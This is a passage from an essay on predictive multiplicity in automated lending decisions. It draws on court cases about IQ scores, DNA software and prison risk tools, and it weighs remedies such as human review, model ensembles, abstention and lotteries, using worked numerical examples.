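Letting a single low score decide the case would be a bad rule, because the more tests someone takes, the more likely he is to get a low score by chance. Someone whose true IQ is 80, on tests with a standard error of 2.5, has about a 2 percent chance of scoring 75 or less on any one test. If he takes ten, the chance of at least one such score is about 21 percent. An applicant who could win by finding a single favourable model would have the same advantage, and could get it more easily. The appeals court replied that it rejected such a rule and had weighed all the evidence together.

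Alabama appealed again, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should treat several IQ scores. After hearing the case, the Court dismissed it on 21 May 2026 as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case (*Hamm v. Smith*, 2026). The decision in Smith's favour therefore stands, and the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner’s life* (2026) reports that this will spare him from execution.

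Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, pointed out that even Alabama did not claim the Constitution requires one particular method. No expert at the trial had used a formula to combine the scores. Justice Alito wanted to give the lower courts guidance. In a part of his dissent that three other justices joined, he named three acceptable methods: a composite score, the median, and an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster.

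The choice matters in Smith's case:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.85 | 72.9 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.80 | 72.3 |
| Lowest score | 72 |

The composite is lower than the average because doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. For five tests with a correlation of r between each pair, it is

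100 − (100 − average) / √((1 + 4r) / 5)

The correlations here are illustrative. If each test has a standard error of 2.5 and the errors are independent, the 95 percent range for the composite is 70.5 to 75.3 with a correlation of 0.85, and 69.8 to 74.7 with 0.80. Alito would let a court reject the claim on the scores alone if the range stays above 70, which it does at 0.85 but not at 0.80. On these figures, Smith's life would depend on which correlation an expert chose. Lenders face a similar problem when they decide how much less accurate a rival model can be and still count as an alternative.

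In another part, which only Justice Thomas joined, Alito objected that the appeals court had found only that Smith's IQ "could be" 70 or less, when Smith had to prove that it was. Sotomayor answered that the trial judge had applied the right standard and found that Smith met it. Both accept that showing a score could be wrong does not prove that it is. Because the scores were uncertain, the judge looked at other evidence, which settled the matter. It included Smith's school records and his trouble living independently, although the state could point out that he understood sentences at an eleventh-grade level.

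Five IQ scores are also better evidence than five models' forecasts. Smith answered new questions at each sitting, so every test added some information about him, but retraining a model on the same records adds no information about Ana.

### Two DNA programs and a laboratory that had not tested one

*People v. Hillary* at first seems the closest case to Ana's. In 2011 someone strangled a 12-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York. The police suspected Nick Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother. A scraping from under the boy's fingernails contained a mixture of DNA, and the state police laboratory could neither include nor exclude Hillary as a contributor.

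The laboratory used a program called TrueAllele. Such programs estimate how much more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture than if he hadn't. TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. Prosecutors charged Hillary anyway, then had the data run through a competing program, STRmix, and wanted to present that result in court.

In *People v. Hillary* (2016), Judge Felix Catena of the St. Lawrence County Court accepted that scientists generally regard STRmix as reliable. He refused to admit the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had never validated the program, not because the result disagreed with another program's. Validating it would have meant testing it on the laboratory's own samples to see whether it gave the expected results.

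STRmix has six settings that depend on the laboratory. John Buckleton, one of its developers, had to choose their values for this case from whatever sources he thought suitable. He set the rate of "drop-in" (stray DNA fragments that turn up in a sample) to zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. He admitted that testing the program in the laboratory was best practice and that he had done the next best thing.

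Catena also excluded a simpler statistic, after Buckleton testified that it "doesn't do a fair job for the defendant" in a case like this one. When prosecutors asked the St. Lawrence County Court to reconsider, Catena replied that nobody disputed the lack of validation.

Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) instead focuses on the claim that STRmix gave inconsistent results, which pointed towards Hillary if an analyst used selected data and away from him if the analyst used all of it. Cybergenetics sells TrueAllele, so it had a reason to present the case as a defeat for its rival. Catena's ruling doesn't rest on this comparison.

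The case would therefore help someone whose lender bought a scoring model and never tested it on the lender's own applicants. But Ana's lender trained and tested its models on its own records, and a court could accept all of Catena's reasoning without asking how the other 99 models voted.

### Risk tools that nobody had checked for Indigenous prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, made a complaint like Carla's about five tools the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on people who weren't Indigenous, and no research had confirmed that the tools worked for Indigenous people.

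Canadian law requires the federal prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about an offender is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges found that the service had breached this duty. It had known for years about concerns that its assessment tools were less accurate for Indigenous offenders, but it kept using them without researching the problem, which it could feasibly have done.

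Ewert won this point without showing that any score was wrong, because the service had to show that it had taken care and lacked the research to do so. On his constitutional claims, he had to show harm, and the same gap in the research meant that he couldn't. The trial judge had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, or that they worked so differently for this group as to be useless.

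The two dissenting judges read the duty much more narrowly. They thought "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age, criminal record and completed courses, and that the service only had to record the tools' scores accurately. A European lender could likewise argue that it only had to record Ana's 0.54 accurately. The majority rejected the dissent's reading, partly because scientists' ability to validate these tools is supposed to be what makes them useful.

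The court granted a declaration that the service had broken the law. According to a summary by the Supreme Court of Canada's staff, Ewert would still have to bring a separate case to challenge any decision the service had made about him. He had been in federal custody for more than 30 years, and the ruling didn't change his security level or bring him closer to parole.

Of the five cases, this is the best precedent for Carla. Her lender has few records of people like her, and it can't answer her by pointing out that all its models agree. But Ewert could rely on long-standing warnings, and the Court required only reasonable steps. A lender that had never had reason to suspect a problem would be in a stronger position than the Canadian prison service.

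### When an agency may choose

Courts usually let a public body choose its own method as long as it can explain the choice. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the officials who license power plants to assume that nothing harmful would escape from nuclear waste once it was permanently buried, although nobody could be sure of that. An appeals court struck the assumption down because it kept the uncertainty out of licensing decisions, but the US Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

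The Supreme Court unanimously restored it. The Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty, explained why it considered the uncertainty too small to affect licensing, and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation. The Court said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its own expertise.

Under this approach, an equally good rival model is weak evidence against an agency, because a challenger who calls the rival equally good admits that the agency's model is as good as any available and was therefore a reasonable choice. A challenger would do better to show, as Ewert did, that the agency had never looked at the uncertainty or, as Lederman did, that it couldn't account for a strange result.

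A court can accept a state's use of a model and still set aside one of its results. McDonough said he lacked the training to design a better way of rating teachers. He left the state's model in place but threw out one teacher's score. If a state agency had refused Ana a benefit, she could try the same approach, accepting that the agency may use its model but asking it to explain why her result changes so much when it retrains the model.

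A method also becomes harder to challenge once experts and courts have accepted it. In a New York case, a defendant asked in August 2025 for a hearing on whether scientists accept STRmix for mixtures that may contain DNA from five or more people, and Judge Karen Gopee refused to hold one. Similarly, a lender that uses logistic regression would have little trouble defending the method, even if its forecast for one applicant were unstable.

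### What the winners had in common

Of the people who won these cases, only Hall did so because the authorities had applied a rigid cutoff despite the measurement's known margin of error.

| Case | Known error range? | Rigid rule? | What the person got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman | No | Yes, fixed shares of teachers in each rating | Rating erased |
| Hall | Yes | Yes, a cutoff of 70 | Chance to present more evidence |
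| Smith | Yes | No | Death sentence set aside |
| Hillary | No, the laboratory had not tested the program | No | Evidence excluded |
| Ewert | No, nobody had tested the tools on people like him | No | Declaration of a breach |

In Hillary's and Ewert's cases, the problem was that nobody had measured the error. The prison service lost because it had not done research that it could have done. Under this reasoning, a lender can't protect itself by choosing not to train a second model that would show how much its forecasts vary.

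The stakes were very high for four of the five. Hall and Smith faced execution, Hillary a murder conviction, and Ewert a long imprisonment on stricter terms. Lederman had much less at stake. The state argued that she had lost no pay, that it had taken no action against her, and that the public couldn't see her score. She still won, which suggests that a claimant doesn't need to be facing death or prison. But one trial court decision is weak support for a general rule.

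All five decision-makers were public bodies, which is the feature of these cases that is hardest to apply to a lender. Bellovin's *Contestability* traces much of the American law to the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City could not stop a person's welfare payments without a hearing at which the person could dispute the evidence. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled for people to whom Michigan had denied assistance because a database wrongly listed them as wanted for felonies.

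Neither case would bind Ana's lender. Even against a public lender, she would have a harder time than the claimant in *Goldberg*, who was already receiving payments when the city stopped them. *Barry* concerned a plain factual mistake, so it is a better precedent for Aisha, the applicant with the wrong debt-to-income ratio, than for Ana.

Bellovin also describes a challenge based on procedure rather than accuracy. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled against a state agency because it had adopted a new method for allocating home care without giving the public proper notice. State agencies have to follow a set procedure when they change their rules, whereas a private lender can replace its model without consulting anyone.

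Ewert's argument is easier to use against private companies than the others because it relied on a statute about accuracy, and some statutes of that kind bind companies. American credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", a duty worded much like the Canadian one, and European law requires the personal data a lender holds to be accurate. A Canadian ruling doesn't bind courts in either place, and an American claimant would still have to show an actual inaccuracy, which Ewert did not do. But the majority's reasoning gives a court a respectable basis for treating a score as information that can be inaccurate, and for asking what the company did to check it.

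The remedies would also help a loan applicant less. Lederman and Hillary each won by having a measurement removed. That was enough because a teacher with no bad rating keeps her ordinary standing, and a defendant is presumed innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. Catena acquitted Hillary less than three weeks after refusing to reopen the DNA ruling. If a court threw out Ana's forecast of 0.54, she would have no forecast and still wouldn't qualify for the loan, because her lender approves only people whose forecast is above 0.70.

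## What should follow a successful challenge

Suppose Ana shows her lender that 40 of its 100 equally good models would have approved her, and the lender accepts that a random seed doesn't justify refusing her. The lender still has to choose a remedy. It could ask a person to decide, combine the models, stop using models for cases like hers, draw lots or lend her the money. Aisha's case is easier because her bank can correct her debt-to-income ratio and run the model again.

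### A pool of 1,000 applicants

The choice also affects other applicants. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, the lender's models give conflicting results for 150. As before, the lender gains 3 on each repaid loan and loses 7 on each default.

| Group | People | Average chance of repaying | Expected result if the lender approves them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models approve | 600 | 0.90 | +1,200 |
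| Disputed, deployed model approves | 70 | 0.72 | +14 |
| Disputed, deployed model refuses | 80 | 0.66 | −32 |
| All models refuse | 250 | well below 0.70 | a loss |

The lender expects to earn 1,214 by following its deployed model. If it also lent to the 80 disputed people it refused, it would earn 1,182, or 2.6 percent less.

An average of 0.66 can hide large differences. Suppose 32 of the 80 have a 0.81 chance of repaying and the other 48 have a 0.56 chance. Lending to the 32 would earn the lender 35.2, and lending to the 48 would lose it 67.2. Ideally, the lender would lend only to the 32, but it can't identify them from the models' disagreement.

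### A fresh decision by a person

A loan officer could read the file, ask for documents the models never used and decide again. Freiesleben and colleagues think the chance to submit such evidence matters most when the model is very uncertain about someone.

If a review costs 0.30, reviewing all 80 refusals costs 24. An officer who always judged correctly would approve the 32 and leave the lender 11.2 better off. An officer who was right 80 percent of the time would approve about 26 of the 32 and about 10 of the 48. Those loans would earn 14.7, so the lender would lose 9.3 after paying for the reviews, which is still much less than it would lose by approving all 80.

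The officer might simply follow the model, and then the review would add little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment on a similar problem. Hansol Lee and three colleagues ran it at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models performed about equally well, but when the researchers converted the predictions into scores from 1 to 10, the scores differed for 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants.

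For each application, the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores to show the admissions officers. The officers saw the first model's score for 9,765 applications and the second's for 9,780, and they didn't know which model a score came from. When the models disagreed, it was therefore random whether the officers saw the applicant's higher or lower score.

Seeing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference also didn't grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened.

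This is encouraging, but less conclusive than Lee and colleagues suggest. They say the 95 percent range for the effect, about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, rules out a substantial effect. But the university admitted only about 4 percent of the applicants the models disagreed about, so an effect of 1.1 points would mean about a quarter more admissions among them.

The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but ignored small differences. The experiment doesn't show which. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide, with no cut-off. A loan officer who reviews Ana's file after an automated refusal, and finds little in it that the model didn't use, could behave very differently.

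Other research that Lee and colleagues review is mixed. Workers on a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, which is what a lender would want from its officers. In another study, people overseeing an automated system were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. After a bail reform in Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended default to set harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

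A lender could run the same experiment on its own reviews by randomly showing the officer either 0.54 or 0.89 for applicants like Ana. If approvals depended on which number officers saw, the officers would not really be making a fresh decision, and the lender should hide the forecast or show them the whole range.

### A majority vote or an average

The lender could instead take a majority vote of all 100 models, or average their forecasts. Black, Raghavan and Barocas note that, of all decision rules, the majority vote disagrees least, on average, with a model drawn at random. It also makes the result depend much less on any one seed.

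*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares several ways of settling disagreements between models. Random selection was 1.17 percent less accurate than averaging the forecasts on one dataset and 4.16 percent less accurate on another. Majority voting was 0.76 and 0.54 percent less accurate than averaging. The best single model was slightly less accurate than averaging on the first dataset but 2.61 percent more accurate on the second, so a lender shouldn't assume that averaging is always the most accurate method.

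Combining models can also make the lender's reasons more stable. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained neural networks on German credit records and compared the five features that mattered most to each network's decisions. On average, two networks with similar accuracy shared fewer than two of those five features. Across their datasets, combining networks roughly doubled key measures of this agreement. An applicant who asks why she was refused would be less likely to get a different answer when the lender retrains its models.

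The main objection to combining models is that the combined model keeps any error its members share. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found that combining models that classify X-ray images reduced disagreement but left some images consistently misclassified. It helped only with images on which the individual models had disagreed. Combining would not help Carla, because all 100 models underestimate her.

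Combining the models wouldn't get Ana a loan either, since she would be refused under 60 of the 100 models and her average forecast is 0.68. She would get a better reason for the refusal, which has some value, but she might feel that her successful challenge had achieved very little. Combining models, or correcting them with a procedure such as Reconcile, makes more sense as a way to build the system than as a remedy for someone who has already been refused.

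### Declining to decide by model

A model can also be designed to give no answer when the vote is too close. Black, Leino and Fredrikson propose selective ensembles, which do this with a statistical test. The test calculates the probability of a vote at least as lopsided as the observed one if the models were really split evenly. If that probability is above a threshold, such as 5 percent, the ensemble abstains.

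An ensemble of ten models gives an answer only if at least nine agree, and otherwise abstains. In tests on seven datasets, these ensembles abstained on 1 to 5 percent of cases in most settings. The answers they did give stayed consistent when the researchers changed the random seeds or removed one training record. A lender with an abstention rate that low could easily have officers decide those cases.

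But the test measures whether the lender knows which way most of its possible models would vote, not whether that majority is right. If those models were evenly split, a vote at least as lopsided as 60 to 40 would occur about 5.7 percent of the time, so the ensemble would abstain on both Ana and Ben. If one more model had refused each of them, the ensemble would have refused them both. If the lender trained 1,000 models and 600 refused Ana, the test would show a clear majority against her, although the models would be just as divided. A lender that wants to identify uncertain cases should therefore abstain when the smaller vote share or the range of forecasts exceeds a fixed level, however many models it trains.

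Abstaining also leaves the application undecided. Black, Leino and Fredrikson let the meaning of an abstention depend on where the model is used. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper about AI agents in businesses, argues that the rate of abstention does not show what happens to the cases the system hands to human reviewers. It therefore evaluates their review as part of the system.

In lending, doing nothing amounts to a refusal. If the lender in the example treated every disputed case this way, the 80 would still have no loans and the 70 would lose theirs. The lender might not mind, because its expected earnings would fall only from 1,214 to 1,200. Declining to use the model is a remedy only if someone then decides the case in another way.

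### A lottery among the disputed cases

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness sometimes requires drawing lots. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have claims to a scarce good. If two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51 percent chance of surviving with it and the other 49 percent, always giving it to the first ignores the second patient's claim, which is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives each patient a chance of getting the kidney, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the kidney itself.

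The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger. If one patient had a 99 percent chance of survival and another had a 1 percent chance, it would be terrible for the second to win. Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to claims in the middle. The strongest claims succeed automatically, and the weakest fail.

One of their methods uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the lottery. It retrains a model on different resamples of the data. Anyone selected by every model gets the good, and a lottery allocates what remains, weighting each person by the share of models that selected them.

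They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, using a hypothetical programme that had places for a quarter of the people and was meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. With random forests, a common type of model, the lottery allocated 32 percent of the places, and the share of places going to people who did stay unemployed that long fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 percent. With single decision trees, whose predictions differ much more from one another, the lottery allocated 74 percent of the places, and the share fell from 62.9 to 61.5 percent.

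Lotteries also make it less likely that every decision-maker turns down the same person. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, with more than two decision-makers, lotteries reduced the rate of universal rejection by more than 20 percent while lowering expected results by about 2 percent.

These are good results for a training programme with limited places, but Jain and colleagues restrict their argument to scarce goods. They don't want criminal courts to draw lots, because each defendant is entitled to a separate judgement. The argument also doesn't suit a lender with money to spare, which refuses Ana because it expects to lose money on her, not because someone else needs the loan more.

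But suppose the lender can make only 70 loans to the 150 disputed applicants. An equal lottery would give each of them a 47 percent chance. The average repayment probability would be 0.688, so the lender would expect to lose 8.4 on these loans instead of gaining 14. On average, about 37 of the 70 people the deployed model approved would not get a loan.

Ana could also complain that she has already been through a lottery. She had a 40 percent chance of approval when the lender trained one model with a random seed, and she was rejected. A new draw with the same odds would give her a second chance but no better reason for the result. The lender would also have to stop her from reapplying repeatedly, because four independent draws would give her an 87 percent chance of at least one approval.

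Black, Raghavan and Barocas think that choosing a model at random for each person suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show. For private lenders, they propose choosing one model at random and using it for everyone, which would give Ana no further remedy from the lender that refused her.

### Approval whenever the models disagree

Ana's preferred remedy would be a rule that approves everyone the models disagree about. It is quick, needs no loan officer and costs this lender only 32. The lender could recover that by earning about 0.05 more on each repaid loan, provided the higher price didn't cause more defaults.

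But of the 80 extra borrowers, about 27 would default, and some of those who defaulted would be worse off than if the lender had refused them. By the lender's own threshold, 48 of the 80 approvals would be unwarranted. This is a problem for Freiesleben and colleagues, and for anyone else who defends reversal by appealing to the lender's own rules.

As a general policy, the rule lowers the threshold for applicants on whom the models disagree. A lender would willingly approve people with a 0.66 chance of repaying if it earned about 3.6 on each good loan instead of 3. There may be good social reasons to make lenders accept more risk, but the lower threshold should then apply to everyone. Under the disagreement rule, the lender would still refuse someone whom every model scored at 0.69, while approving a group whose average is 0.66. The person at 0.69 would be a better risk than most of that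 group and would be refused only because the models agreed.

The rule would also give the lender a reason to hide disagreement, since it would have to approve fewer people if it found fewer disputes. A rule that requires only a review has the same weakness, but the lender would gain less by evading it, because a review costs less than a bad loan.

The results for the invented pool compare as follows. The review figures include the officers' time.

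| What the lender does | Loans to the 150 disputed applicants | Expected result for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the deployed model's decisions | 70 | 1,214 |
| Has an officer who is always right review the 80 refusals | 102 | 1,225 |
| Has an officer who is right 80% of the time review them | about 105 | 1,205 |
| Refuses everyone in dispute | 0 | 1,200 |
| Holds an equal lottery for 70 loans | 70 | 1,192 |
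| Approves everyone in dispute | 150 | 1,182 |

A majority vote is missing because its result depends on how the votes fall among the 150.

### What the public would choose

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 358 American adults how an organisation should proceed when two equally good models disagree. They explained the problem with a picture of two models that each misidentify a different animal. Each participant then read about one of eight decisions, such as a tax audit, a tumour scan or a free seat upgrade, and chose one remedy from each of eight pairs.

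| Remedy | How often people chose it when offered |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 79.5% |
| Train a more complex model | about 60% |
| Give the person the good outcome | about 58% |
| Keep the original model's decision | about 42% |
| Give the person the bad outcome | about 33% |
| Decide at random | 27.9% |

The researchers' wording of the options doesn't seem to explain the preference for a human. Before seeing the options, participants answered an open question about what should happen, and 244 of the 358 suggested a human decision, while only 10 suggested chance. The preference was stronger when the stakes were higher.

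People's dislike of lotteries conflicts with Jain and colleagues' proposal. It is also slightly puzzling that keeping the original model's decision was more popular than a random choice, since, as Meyer and colleagues point out, someone who faces the system once has no mathematical reason to prefer either. Participants may have valued a predictable system, or may not have realised how much chance goes into choosing a model.

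None of the eight decisions was about a loan, and the participants were not told that the models disagreed about them personally. Learning about the disagreement generally didn't make them think the use of AI was less fair. The study still suggests that many people would see a human review as a proper answer to Ana's complaint and a lottery as an insult. It doesn't show whether the human expert would decide well.

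Meyer and colleagues suggest combining the two most popular remedies. An organisation would first use a better model to reduce disagreement, then send the cases that remain ambiguous to a person. They also warn that combining models can hide disagreement and make a decision harder to challenge. The lender should therefore keep the individual forecasts. Otherwise, Ana's file would show only an average of 0.68 and look the same as Ben's.

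### The people who don't contest

So far, the lender has treated all 80 disputed refusals alike. But suppose only eight of the 80 applicants complain, and the lender reverses those eight refusals. If the eight are typical of the group, this costs the lender only 3.2. The other 72 have the same evidence in their favour but remain refused, perhaps because they didn't know the models disagreed or had no time to complain.

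One possible defense of this is that people who challenge a decision know something about themselves that isn't in the model's data. If the eight had an average repayment probability of 0.75, the lender would gain 4 by approving them. But once people learned that every challenge succeeds, those unlikely to repay would challenge too, and a challenge would no longer be evidence that the applicant is likely to repay.

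For the same reason, a lender's reversal rate would be hard to interpret. If officers approved four of the eight, the rate would be 50 percent, but this wouldn't show that half of the other 72 deserved loans. The eight might have had the strongest cases, or more help with their paperwork. To estimate how many of the 72 did deserve loans, the lender would have to review a random sample of the refusals nobody contested.

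Contesting also corrects only mistaken refusals, because applicants who were approved won't ask for a review. Suppose that, of the 70 disputed applicants the lender approved, 42 have a 0.80 chance of repaying and 28 have a 0.60 chance. The lender expects to lose a total of 28 on the second group. An officer who always judged correctly could find them at a cost of 21, so the lender would gain by checking these approvals.

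Taking back a loan that someone has already relied on would be unfair. The lender could avoid this by checking for disagreement between models before it sends out any decisions, and having an officer review all 150 disputed applications. Applicants would then benefit without needing to know about rival models. Reviewing them all would cost 45, compared with 2.4 for reviewing the eight complaints, which helps explain why a lender might prefer to wait for complaints.

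The problem is worse when the number of places is fixed, as at a selective university or a lender with only enough money for 670 loans. Every reversal then takes a place from someone else. If the lender gave loans to all 80 disputed applicants it had refused, it would have to take them from the 70 disputed applicants it had approved and from 10 people whom every model approves. Its expected earnings would fall by 66, about twice as much as when it could make more loans.

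The 70 would then have the same complaint the 80 had, because equally good models disagree about them too. If disagreement were enough for a reversal, the 70 could demand their loans back, and the lender could not end the dispute. The lender could reserve a few loans until it finished its reviews, so that nobody had to give one up, but it would still need a better reason than the models' disagreement to decide who gets them.
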